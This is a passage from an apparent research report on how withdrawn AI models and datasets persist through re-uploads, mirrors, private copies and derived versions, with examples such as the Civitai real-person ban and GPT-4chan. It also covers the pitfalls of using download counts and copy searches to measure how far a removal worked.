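Many users may have gone to a repackaged version instead. The makers of a popular image-generation program had combined several versions of Mage-Flow, including some quantized files, into a repository for their users. In August the program's documentation listed this repository as the source for the files, but it had only two recorded downloads by 26 July. That is suspiciously low for such a source, even though the model was only four days old. The repository lists only weights, without the configuration file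 that Hugging Face normally counts, so the counter may have missed most downloads. If so, this could be the most used copy of Mage-Flow.

The number of derivatives depends on what one counts. The Hugging Face page for *Mage-Flow* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the model, links to 20 models. If these include Microsoft's six, other people had published 14, which would be a mix of re-uploads and quantized and repackaged copies.

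Matching file hashes could give an even more misleading total. A developer who converted the models for Apple computers found that two components, which interpret the prompt and translate between images and the model's internal format, are identical in all six versions. They take up 9.2 of each version's 17.5 gigabytes. The larger one comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so the same file could appear in unrelated models. The remaining 8.2 gigabytes, which generate the images, differ between versions, so only a match on that part identifies a particular version.

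### Time online, size, licence and popularity

Copies of all four models survive, and with none that vanished completely to compare them to, these cases can't show which features make a model more likely to survive. They do show that a model doesn't need to be online for long. WizardLM-2 was online for the shortest time, and its 141-billion-parameter version is by far the largest model of the group, but people still copied it.

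In at least three of the cases, people had re-uploaded the model before the withdrawal or on the same day. Withdrawing a model without notice prevents a last-minute rush to copy it, but does not affect copies people made out of enthusiasm or habit in the first hours or days after release.

Among the three models with a recent count, monthly downloads of a re-upload range from seven to 2.36 million. The older models had more downloads, even though interest usually fades with time. Size doesn't explain the order. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest and most downloaded, is also the smallest, but Mage-Flow is smaller than VibeVoice 7B and had about a thousandth of its downloads.

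Existing popularity is a better explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been available for nearly two years, with thousands of derivatives and much software that loaded it by name. Many adapters can't work without it, so its users had a strong reason to find a replacement for the missing repository. Mage-Flow had about a week to build a following, and much larger image models were available as substitutes. VibeVoice falls in between, with little time online but large early demand. Popularity fits all three cases, but so could almost any somewhat flexible explanation, and the Mage-Flow count may miss its main source.

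The licences are too similar to test whether their terms affect how many copies remain public. Microsoft released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute a model, and WizardLM-2 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids certain uses but also allows redistribution. None of these licences gave the developer an easy legal basis for removing an unchanged copy. A model whose licence forbids redistribution might leave fewer public copies, but people might then share it privately, and those copies would not be counted.

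Some re-uploaders may agree to remove a copy even when the licence permits redistribution. The owner of the Mage-Flow re-upload from around 30 July relies on the MIT licence, repeats Microsoft's statement that the model is for research only, and offers to remove the copy if a rights holder asks. The copy may therefore still be online because Microsoft chose not to ask.

The main evidence that a community re-upload can become the usual source comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where download counts, forum advice and code changes all support the claim. VibeVoice 7B provides some support, because other people made copies and quantized versions from re-uploads. For WizardLM-2, the evidence shows only that copies exist.

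### Withdrawals that attract no notice

Journalists had a reason to write about WizardLM-2 because copies of it had spread. If a developer deletes an obscure model that nobody has saved, few people would notice, and journalists would have no such story to report. Any collection of famous withdrawals will therefore overrepresent those that failed to take the model out of circulation.

The size of this bias depends on how much likelier a withdrawal is to attract notice when a copy survives:

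share of noticed withdrawals with copies = s × r₁ ÷ (s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀)

Here s is the true share of withdrawals that leave a public copy, r₁ is the chance that people notice such a withdrawal, and r₀ is the chance that they notice one that leaves no copy. Suppose only 30% of withdrawals leave a copy, and people notice 20% of those but 1% of the others. About 90% of the noticed withdrawals would then have surviving copies. If someone picked four noticed cases at random, the chance that all four had copies would be 64%. If people noticed both kinds equally often, the chance would be under 1%.

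Most withdrawals could therefore be effective even though copies were found in all four cases. These cases prove that a withdrawal can fail to remove a model, but they provide very little evidence of how often that happens.

The bias also affects the download counts. A re-upload with millions of downloads is easier to find than one with three, because forum users recommend it and Hugging Face's search ranks it highly. An average over the copies that a researcher finds would therefore exaggerate how much use a typical copy gets.

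Some people save models that nobody has threatened to withdraw. One Hugging Face account devoted to backups listed 15 models in about September 2025, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters. The seven copies with visible counts had between 5 and 39 downloads each, but any of them could become the main source if its original disappeared. Such backups suggest that a newly released model from a well-known developer is quite likely to have a copy somewhere, and these are the models whose withdrawal people notice. The share of withdrawn models that leave copies may therefore be high for prominent models and low for the rest.

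Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 also disappeared from their official pages, and users soon found unofficial copies. Without dated counts, news reports of cases like this can't show how downloads and derivatives changed after withdrawal.

A better approach is to compare saved versions of hub-stats, which would reveal every repository that vanished between two dates, whether or not anyone wrote about it. A researcher could exclude renamed repositories, keep those with more than, say, 1,000 downloads, draw 200 at random and search for copies of each in the same way. If 60 had copies, the estimated share would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The download counts in the same files could supply the baseline that all four famous cases lack.

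## Models removed by hosting platforms

A hosting platform can remove thousands of models at once without their makers' agreement. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. People had used such models to make sexual images of women without their consent. The ban is better documented than most withdrawals because researchers had already collected data on the site and a journalist later searched for the deleted models elsewhere.

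### The Civitai ban and the re-uploads

Civitai blamed new laws and pressure from payment processors for its ban on content depicting real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing their models. Users had begun organising to save the models earlier that month, and hundreds joined a chat group whose members copied the files to Hugging Face.

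404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there in July 2025. The re-uploaders used titles such as "Test model", so searching for the names of the people the models imitate would not have worked. The reporter instead used a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers who studied the site in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). The list gave each model's name, old address and file hash, which the reporter looked up in an index that the re-uploaders kept of their copies.

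The re-uploads represent about 10% of the deleted models, but both counts are minimums. The true share would be lower if Civitai deleted more than 50,000 models, and higher if the index was incomplete or the reporter looked up only part of the list. Researchers could avoid relying on the index by comparing the listed hashes directly with those of files on Hugging Face, as storage researchers have done for other files.

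Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from the AI publication Transformer. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, and the company removed some but left others. It did not ban the few users who seemed to have uploaded much of the material. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines.

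In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those users still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. Many similar tools were still available. The next month, US senator Hassan (2026) wrote to Hugging Face asking how people could report tools used to make intimate images of them, and set a deadline of 20 August.

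These reports show that Hugging Face removed part of the material but not how much. No later count of the 5,000 has turned up. Repeating the search with the same list would show how many remain, and repeating it every few months would show how quickly they disappear.

### Downloads before the ban

The best figures from before the ban come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute paper that counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. Those models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022, an average of about 433 each. The 100 most popular had 1.43 million downloads, so 0.3% of the models accounted for nearly 10% of the total.

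The number of models is roughly consistent with the 50,000 deletions. Users uploaded almost 2,400 such models in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,000. Wagner and Cetinic used a different marker, a flag for models of real people, and found 33,804 adapters with it in January 2025.

The surviving tenth of the models did not necessarily receive a tenth of the downloads. The re-uploaders may have saved the most popular models first, or whatever they already had on their disks. Matching the 5,000 surviving models to their old download counts would show their share, but nobody seems to have published the result.

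A before-and-after comparison of the May ban also needs a baseline from before 23 April, when Civitai tightened its content rules. Civitai also made content that imitated real people harder to find and stopped creators earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Downloads may therefore have been falling for a month before the ban, so a baseline from early May could make the ban's effect look too small.

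The rush to save models would instead have raised the count. The 14.9 million downloads average about 573,000 a month, so one person saving all 50,000 models would add almost 9% to a typical month, without any new interest in using them. Neither problem affects Hawkins and colleagues' figures, because they stop in December, but they were nearly five months old when the ban came.

### Many small files, few re-uploaders

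When a developer withdraws a model, researchers usually have one set of weights to look for, but Civitai removed tens of thousands of small files from many different people. About 80% of the "Celebrity" models were adapters. The popular base models these adapters need stayed available elsewhere, so each re-uploaded adapter restores full access for anyone who has the right base model.

These adapters are also poor substitutes for one another, because each imitates a particular person. Even if Civitai's ban removed 90% of them from public view, it does not help a woman whose likeness is in the remaining 10%.

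The original models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded a single model, while one had uploaded 975. Re-uploading appears to be more concentrated. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that hosting platforms prohibit or restrict, a wider group than models of real people. It traced 3,820 files listed by one archive to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts.

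Over a third of those repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two held the same 9,982 files. Counting repositories would treat each of these two as one copy, while counting files would give 19,964, twice the number of distinct files. Banning one account could remove thousands of copies, but the same files would remain available in the duplicate repository.

About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one. A search by declared base model or by description would therefore miss most of them.

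Some developers also publish the same model on several platforms. Wang and colleagues found 2,093 models, nearly 9% of their sample, whose descriptions linked to a version on another site. If one platform removes such a model, the developer's own copy on another may still be online, and a search limited to re-uploads would miss it.

### Three shares with different denominators

Three sources give a percentage for models that remained available after removal, and the percentages range from about 10% to 63%:

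| Source | Share | Starting group | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | About 10% | Models of real people that Civitai deleted | Those found on Hugging Face |
| Wang and colleagues | 12% | Prohibited or restricted models listed by an archive | Those no longer on their original platform |
| Cui and colleagues | 63% | Models that forum users shared through one archive | Those deleted at least once from their original platform |

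The last figure comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of a forum where people exchange fake sexual images. The study kept only links that still worked, so it could not include deleted models with no surviving copy.

Only 404 Media started from deleted models, so only its figure estimates how many survived. The other two sources started from available copies and counted how many had lost their originals. For example, if a platform deleted 1,000 models and an archive saved 10 of them, along with 5 that are still on the platform, two thirds of the archive's models would have lost their originals, even though only 1% of the deleted models had survived.

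Wang and colleagues' 12% is 997 of the 8,318 prohibited or restricted models that the archive listed. Their abstract presents it as a share of all such models in the study, but the 997 are only 4.2% of the full sample of 23,947.

### Displacement between platforms

If downloads fall on a platform that bans a model, some of the demand may have moved to another platform. This is called displacement, and measuring it requires figures from both:

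share displaced = rise in downloads elsewhere caused by the ban ÷ fall in downloads on the first platform caused by the ban

Suppose a group of models gets 100,000 downloads a month on platform A and 10,000 on platform B. Platform A bans them, and downloads on B rise to 40,000. Downloads on A fall by 100%, but total downloads across both platforms fall by 64%, from 110,000 to 40,000, because 30% of A's downloads have moved to B.

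This calculation assumes that the two platforms count alike. If they don't, the result can change a great deal:

| How B counts | Combined total before, in A's units | Combined total after | Fall | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for each download A would count | 105,000 | 20,000 | 81% | 15% |
| The same as A | 110,000 | 40,000 | 64% | 30% |
| One for every two downloads A would count | 120,000 | 80,000 | 33% | 60% |

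The most striking evidence of movement away from Civitai is from April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the number of new prohibited or restricted models across eight sites peaked that month and that the archive had 62% of them. Most of the archive's additions came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

The team calls this a migration and suggests that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. The timing makes a link with the rules likely, but the archive lists models from other sites, so a single bulk import would produce the same pattern. The number of new models on Civitai also fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Those figures would omit models that Civitai deleted before the team collected its data, but they still fit copying to the archive better than developers leaving Civitai.

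Evidence from discussion forums is weaker. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that mentions of tools and files for making such images were more frequent on the message board 4chan in July and August 2025. They describe this as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they include no earlier period for comparison. June's total also covers only 22 days, so July would have 41% more mentions than June even at a constant daily rate.

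Medeiros and colleagues quote one 4chan user who wrote that the ban had forced people to make new private models. This is a different kind of displacement, because a search for old file hashes would never find the new models. Copies could also move to places that only members can see, and public counts would make the ban look more effective than it was.

Keyword searches can't show whether the number of abusive image generators rose or fell after the ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 results on Civitai and Hugging Face for words associated with such models. Some of the words, such as "realistic", are also common in harmless models, and the search would miss re-uploads with generic names.

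Wagner and Cetinic conclude that harmful models can migrate rather than disappear, and the 5,000 re-uploads show that some did. It is still unknown whether most of the others disappeared from public view or moved somewhere nobody has searched.

### Comparing download counts across platforms

Hawkins and colleagues also compared models of real people on the two platforms, and their figures show how misleading the raw counts can be. For models based on Flux, an image generator released in August 2024, they report:

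| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real people | 1,085 | 186 |
| Downloads | 721,705 | 75,632 |
| Period covered | Lifetime | One month |

Civitai's download total is 9.5 times the monthly Hugging Face figure, but if it built up evenly from August to December, it comes to about 144,000 a month, or 1.9 times that figure. The study also excluded models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, so the two groups met different popularity thresholds.

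Even as monthly figures, the counts would not be equivalent, since Hugging Face counts requests for certain files and Civitai may count something else. Hugging Face also publishes only one count per repository, so the count for a re-uploaded collection of 9,982 files does not show which files people wanted. A repository of adapter weights with no configuration file may even show no downloads. Subtracting the re-uploads' downloads from the originals' would therefore compare one model's count with a whole collection's, or with an uninformative zero.

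Archives can overstate downloads. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads per model on the archive, against 1,549 on Civitai and 699 on Hugging Face. They take this as a sign that the archive is important in spreading the models. However, the archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so its counts may be carried over from the original pages. If so, adding them to Civitai's would count the same downloads twice, and the high average would reflect the models' popularity before they were archived.

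### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan, an early case of platform removal, has a download count from shortly before its removal, unlike the famous developer withdrawals. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, released the language model in June 2022 after fine-tuning it on posts from a 4chan board full of racist and other hateful messages. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported more than 1,400 downloads from Hugging Face before the platform closed access.

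Hugging Face restricted access to the model in stages. It first kept the model on the condition that it carried clear warnings and that visitors could not run it on the page, as the company's chief executive explained in KCramer's discussion *Decision to Post*. After users objected, the company rushed out its new gating feature and applied it to the model. The gate already affected access, since one user reported that the model would not load even after clicking the gating button. Hugging Face later disabled access completely. A study that recorded only this final step would date the start of the restrictions too late.

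*AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, in AI Business, mistakenly reported this download count as "over 1,000 users". The Gradient also claimed that the downloads were clearly not by academics who wanted the model for research, which a download count cannot show.

Several people posted copies on other services. The official source had served 1,400 downloads, but without comparable figures for the copies, it is unclear what share of later demand the removal stopped.

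### Removing one model and leaving similar ones

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left others with similar marketing online, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The same uploader still had several models advertised as unrestricted. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed only that model.

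In July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for cyberattacks. The total also excludes models whose safeguards were removed but that lack the tags.

When a platform removes a model but leaves similar ones online, researchers can use the remaining models as a comparison group if people are unlikely to switch to them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the platform had taken down models that imitate Xi's singing but left similar models of Joe Biden. Someone who wants Xi's voice has little use for Biden's, so the Biden models could serve as a comparison.

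Models for cyberattacks are much easier to swap. Suppose five similar models each get 1,000 downloads a week. The platform removes one, and its users split evenly among the other four, which rise to 1,250 each. The group still gets 5,000 downloads a week. A researcher who used the other four as a comparison group would add their rise of 250 to the removed model's loss of 1,000 and conclude that the removal had prevented 1,250 downloads a week, when it had prevented none.

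## Copies that public counts miss

Public download counts and searches for re-uploads cover only the copies that platforms display. Other copies are on personal disks and in company storage, or reach people through other model hubs, regional mirrors, file-sharing networks and hosted services. Any of these copies can supply new users after the official source closes, and most of the copies are not included in a public count.

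| Place | Public number | What it measures | What a study understates by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal disks | None, except for servers left open to the internet | Addresses that list the model | Existing holdings |
| Company stores | None | – | Hosted use, and also acquisitions and holdings if the company passes the files on |
| Other model hubs | Download or "pull" totals | Requests, under unpublished rules | New acquisitions and existing holdings |
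| Regional mirrors | None found | – | New acquisitions and existing holdings |
| File-sharing networks | Participants online | Connections at one moment | New acquisitions and existing holdings |
| Hosted services | Shares of text processed on one service | Volume of use, not users | Hosted use |

### Personal disks and company stores

Nobody can directly count the models on other people's disks. The closest estimate comes from servers left open to the internet. Many of them run Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in password check, so anyone who connects to an open server can see which models are installed. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues searched for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded the models on each.

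On the last day, 16,059 addresses responded, compared with 152,137 over the whole year. Neither figure is a count of holders. Half of the addresses responded on five days or fewer, and a server that got a new address every five days would count as 73 addresses over the year. The scan also couldn't reach computers behind firewalls or home routers, so it probably missed most personal computers.

The servers listed 26,087 different model names, but a name is weak evidence of which weights a server holds. Ollama has a documented command for copying a model under a new name. A search for a withdrawn model's name would miss a server that had only a renamed copy, and a total of all names would count the model twice on a server that had both the original and the copy.

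Even so, a scan like this comes closer than any download count to measuring how many copies people still have. The default version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, still appeared on 360 of the 362 days with results, and on about 1,400 servers on an average day. The team has published tables of how often each model name appeared. If the tables cover the right dates, a researcher could check whether fewer servers list a model after its withdrawal. The researcher should compare the share of servers listing the model, not the number, because the total number of open servers grew by 53% over the year.

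A fall in the share would still be hard to interpret. About 6% of the addresses dropped out each day and new ones replaced them. If new servers couldn't obtain the withdrawn model, it would soon disappear from the scan, even if every previous owner still had the files. On 11 of the days, the scan also reached unusually few servers or models, so a sudden dip may be unrelated to the withdrawal.

Companies can share one download among many machines, as in the earlier example of the laboratory with 500 machines. Dragonfly's *ModelScope* guide describes software that lets machines in a cluster pass pieces of a model to one another, to avoid the slowdown that occurs when many services request the same large files from storage at once.

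This sharing hides how heavily the company uses the model, but it doesn't distort the count of who holds it, because the company is one party either way. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud providers and other online services may also cache weights for their products. If a cloud provider gives its customers their own copies from that cache, each customer becomes a new holder without adding to Hugging Face's download count.

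Companies may not know which models they hold either. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* page describes a tool that shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member has downloaded and when they last downloaded any. The tool doesn't record which repositories the data came from, and Hugging Face keeps these records for only 90 days. An administrator who wanted to delete every internal copy of a withdrawn model would have to search the company's disks.

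### Other hubs and regional mirrors

*Models Are Codes* (2024) compared 15 model hubs in July 2024 and found that Hugging Face was by far the largest, with 752,269 models. Spark NLP had 41,346 and Alibaba's ModelScope had 5,749. These figures are old, and they are a poor guide to traffic because a small hub can still have all the popular models.

Some software automatically downloads models from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face. Xinference, a program for running models, uses Hugging Face by default but switches to ModelScope if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources* page. Downloads from ModelScope don't add to Hugging Face's count, and these users might not notice if the developer withdrew the model from Hugging Face alone.

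No published rule for how ModelScope counts downloads has turned up. Alibaba's *Source code for swift.hub.snapshot_download* shows an older version of the program that downloads models from the platform. Before downloading a whole repository, the program requests a list of the files and marks this request with a "snapshot" flag, unless a setting shows that it is running in an automated test. This would make sense if ModelScope counted flagged requests and Alibaba wanted to exclude its own tests, but the code doesn't show what the platform does with the flag.

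If ModelScope does count flagged requests, downloading a repository with 12 GGUF files would add one to its count, whereas Hugging Face would add 12. The count would still include repeat users. The program requests the list before it checks which files are already on the disk, so someone who loaded a saved model every day could add a download every day without receiving any weights. Other companies' automated tests would also count unless they used the same setting as Alibaba's.

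Ollama has its own model library and shows the total number of "pulls" for each model. In an undated copy of the list, Llama 3.1 had 114.1 million pulls and DeepSeek-R1 had 85 million. We found no rule for this count either. The command that downloads a model also updates an existing copy, fetching only the parts that have changed. If updates count as pulls, a frequently updated model would have a higher total than an equally popular one that never changed.

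Ollama's totals also combine different sizes. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and all three contribute to the 114.1 million. If only the largest version disappeared from the library, the total would keep rising and wouldn't reveal the withdrawal.

A study that ignores pulls and ModelScope downloads will understate new acquisitions. Adding them to Hugging Face's total doesn't give an accurate count either, because the platforms may count different things and anyone who used two of them would be counted twice. Reporting each platform's change over time separately is safer.

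A regional mirror gives people another way to download a hub's repositories, often because the hub is hard for them to reach. Downloads from a mirror that stores its own copies don't add to Hugging Face's count, and they can continue after a model is withdrawn. A mirror that forwards every request to Hugging Face may still add to the count, but it can't supply the model after the withdrawal. We found no download counts from regional mirrors.

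### File-sharing networks

BitTorrent lets people who download the same files send pieces of them to one another. The participants connected at a given time are called a swarm, and those with a complete copy are called seeds. Many swarms use a tracker, a server that helps participants find one another. No study of swarms for AI models has turned up, so the evidence comes from research on other files, most of it more than ten years old.

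A public tracker can provide the current number of seeds and downloaders, according to *Understanding BitTorrent Through Real Measurements* (2011). An observer can also ask it for participants' internet addresses, but usually gets only some of them at a time. In *Pushing BitTorrent Locality to the Limit* (2010), each reply contained between 50 and 200 addresses drawn at random. The researchers repeated their requests until they could expect to have at least 90% of the swarm. If a swarm has P participants and each reply contains N of them, the expected share after R requests is:

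share found = 1 − (1 − N ÷ P)ᴿ

For a swarm of 1,000 and replies of 200 addresses, 11 requests would find about 91%.

That is 91% of the participants the tracker knows about. Others find one another through a directory that their own programs maintain jointly. *Understanding the evolution of multimedia content in the Internet through BitTorrent glasses* (2017) reports that two thirds of download sessions used trackers. Tracker operators may also add fake addresses to mislead copyright holders, though the 2010 researchers doubted there were enough to affect their results much.

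Even a complete list of participants would omit anyone who had the model but had stopped sharing it. The count also depends on how long an observer records addresses. Suppose that 120 people have a complete copy of a model and each runs the file-sharing program for two hours a day, at times spread evenly around the clock. An observer would find 10 of them online at any moment, on average, and all 120 over a full day. If everyone's address changed daily, the observer would have 3,600 addresses after 30 days.

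*Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (2009) notes that the number of seeds gives only a rough idea of whether people can still get a file. The participants in a swarm may hold every piece between them even when none is a seed, and a swarm with one seed may stop working when that person disconnects. Most of the roughly 150,000 swarms in *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021), recorded daily over ten days in November 2011, were small, although more than 90% of those with over two participants had at least one seed. A withdrawn model that few people want could depend on one or two computers.

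A members-only tracker may not show even these numbers to outsiders. According to a forum post from December 2026, the public catalogue of one such tracker had 33 entries but no copy counts.

### Hosted services

Hosted use adds no downloads, so it needs a separate measure. The available public data come from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens (small units of text) that models process on its service. In Lambert and Brand's data, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model tokens in January 2026 (31.1%), followed by Xiaomi (27.2%).

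In downloads, however, Alibaba's Qwen models were far ahead of DeepSeek's by March 2026, with 942 million of the roughly 2 billion that Lambert and Brand tracked. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Qwen's small models run on ordinary computers and account for a large part of its downloads, while DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that most people can use them only through a hosting service. A fall in downloads after a very large model is withdrawn is therefore a poor guide to how many people still use it.

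OpenRouter's figures cover only each month's top ten models, so a withdrawn model in eleventh place would look the same as one nobody used. Token counts also measure the amount of text rather than the number of people, so one company processing documents all night may use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

### What developers can monitor after release

Developers have little more information than outsiders once their weights are public. Casper and colleagues list monitoring open-weight models after release as an open technical problem and review three kinds of tools that might help.

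A watermark is a signal that a developer puts into a model so that people can recognise the model later, such as a pattern in the weights or an unusual response to certain inputs. Casper and colleagues report that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make current watermarks undetectable. This is a serious weakness after a withdrawal, because many surviving copies are likely to be quantized.

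Heritage inference means tracing a model's origin from its weights, as Horwitz and colleagues did. Casper and colleagues say that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and that continuous monitoring would have to keep up with perhaps thousands of uploads a day. Tracing one withdrawn model is much easier, since a researcher only has to compare that model with each candidate. Casper and colleagues also describe merges as unsolved, though Bin Adil and Aamir have since made some progress on them with their tool.

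Proof of training uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for instance that the developer left out certain data. It currently requires too much computation for large models, and Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful for safety only in niche cases.

Tools for identifying copies of a model help when somebody has already found a copy or can test a hosted model. They can't reveal a copy on a private disk. Better tools would make the count of public copies more accurate, but the number of private holders would remain unknown.

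Developers have a better chance to monitor use before they release all the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which part of a model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The developer could then log every use and end access by switching off the server. However, a model deployed this way is not open-weight, because users never have all the weights. Split deployment is also slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

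Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 prominent models and model families and found no mention of provenance methods or staged release. They caution that developers may use methods they don't document.

### Bounds on copies and holders

If a researcher finds 50 public copies and confirms from their hashes or weights that they are genuine, at least 50 copies existed on the day of the check. The total is higher if the researcher missed any. Fewer than 50 people may have uploaded them, since one person can upload several copies. The lower bound also goes out of date as owners and platforms remove copies.

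A published total of derivatives may be well below this bound. Lambert and Brand, for example, leave out GGUF copies, similar versions for Apple computers, and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. That is reasonable for measuring how much people build on each model, but a researcher who used their totals to study a withdrawal would miss many of the copies closest to the original.

A download total doesn't reliably set an upper or lower limit on the number of holders. A test program might download a model a thousand times and delete the files after each run, leaving no holders, while a company might download it once and then give it to 5,000 customers.

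Reasonable assumptions don't narrow the range much. Suppose that a model has a million downloads and that between 1% and 20% of them went to a party that didn't already have it. Each of those parties then passed the model to between zero and two others, and between 30% and 90% of everyone who received it kept it:

lowest number of holders = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.3 = 3,000

highest number of holders = 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 3 × 0.9 = 540,000

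The highest figure is 180 times the lowest. Surveying users might narrow some of these ranges, but counting downloads more accurately would not.

### Estimating the copies that searches missed

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group to see how many have marks. Two separate searches for a model's copies can be used in the same way to estimate how many copies exist.

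Suppose that a search by name finds 40 copies, a search by file hash finds 30, and 20 copies appear in both. Together the searches have found 50 different copies. The name search found 20 of the 30 copies in the hash search, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all copies, then the total is:

estimated copies = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

About 10 copies would then have escaped both searches. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70.

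The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a copy found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This is doubtful for AI models, because an uploader who keeps the original name may also be more likely to leave the files unchanged, which makes the copy easy to find both ways. If so, the searches overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low.

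In the next example there are really 120 copies, 24 of them prominent and 96 obscure. Within each group the searches are independent:

| Copies | True number | Found by name | Found by hash | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 24 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Obscure | 96 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 96 |
| All together | 120 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The combined searches produce the same 40, 30 and 20 as before, so the researcher would again estimate 60, half the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total of 120, but only if the researcher can tell which copies belong in which group. The estimate for obscure copies is also sensitive to small changes because only two appeared in both searches. If three had, the estimate would have dropped from 96 to 64.

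Both searches must also look for the same kind of copy. A name search can find quantized copies, which a search for the original's hashes can't. If 15 of the 40 copies found by name are quantized, only the other 25 belong in the calculation:

estimated unchanged copies = 25 × 30 ÷ 20 = 37.5

Including the quantized copies would raise the estimate to 60 and wrongly suggest that many unchanged copies were still undiscovered. To estimate the number of quantized copies, the researcher would need a different second search, such as one that compares weights.

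No form of this calculation covers copies that neither search could have found. If an uploader has renamed a model and split its weights into different files, it won't match by name or by file hash. The searches also miss copies that people never put online. If 500 people had the model on private disks, the searches would still find 40 and 30 copies, and the estimate would still be 60.

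## Use of withdrawn models and datasets in papers and code

Public counts don't include copies kept on private disks, but the owner of a copy may reveal it later by publishing research or software that names the model. Such a mention can be better evidence of use than a download, because people who report results from a model have normally run it. The most thorough study of such mentions tracked datasets rather than models.

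### Face datasets withdrawn in 2019

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined three datasets for developing software that recognises faces or people. MS-Celeb-1M is a Microsoft collection of face images, and DukeMTMC consists of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in April 2019 after critics raised privacy concerns. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, stayed available.

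In December 2020 the team searched an index of academic papers for those that cited each dataset or one of its better-known derived versions. They sampled 20% of the papers for each dataset, up to 400, across publication years, which gave 946 different papers. Peng recorded which version of the data, if any, each paper had used.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Citing papers found | 1,393 | 1,404 |
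| Papers sampled | 275 | 276 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| – of the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| – of derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| – of models trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

Scaling up from the 20% sample gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The team regards its counts as lower bounds because its list of derived datasets was incomplete and the index did not cover every paper.

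DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset that stayed online, accounted for 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses. It contains cropped images for testing whether software can recognise the same person in different videos. The team found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, so a search for the original alone would have suggested that the withdrawal had worked. Nearly half of the MS-Celeb-1M uses involved models that other people had trained on the images, and those models can run without the images.

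The same team's post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* reports 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The post dates the withdrawal to June 2019 instead of April. This discrepancy doesn't affect a count of papers from 2020, but it would affect a count that began on the withdrawal date.

These figures show that use continued, but not how much use the withdrawals prevented. Assuming each use came from a different paper, 64% of the sampled papers that used DukeMTMC data appeared in 2020, compared with 30% for MS-Celeb-1M. Research with DukeMTMC was therefore probably growing quickly. The study doesn't estimate whether it would have grown faster without the withdrawal.

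Identifying the dataset used in a paper was also difficult. The team could not do so for 42 of 446 citations and had trouble with about 50 more. One paper named DukeMTMC and cited its creators, but gave image counts that exactly matched DukeMTMC-ReID. A search by name would have counted it as a use of the withdrawn original.

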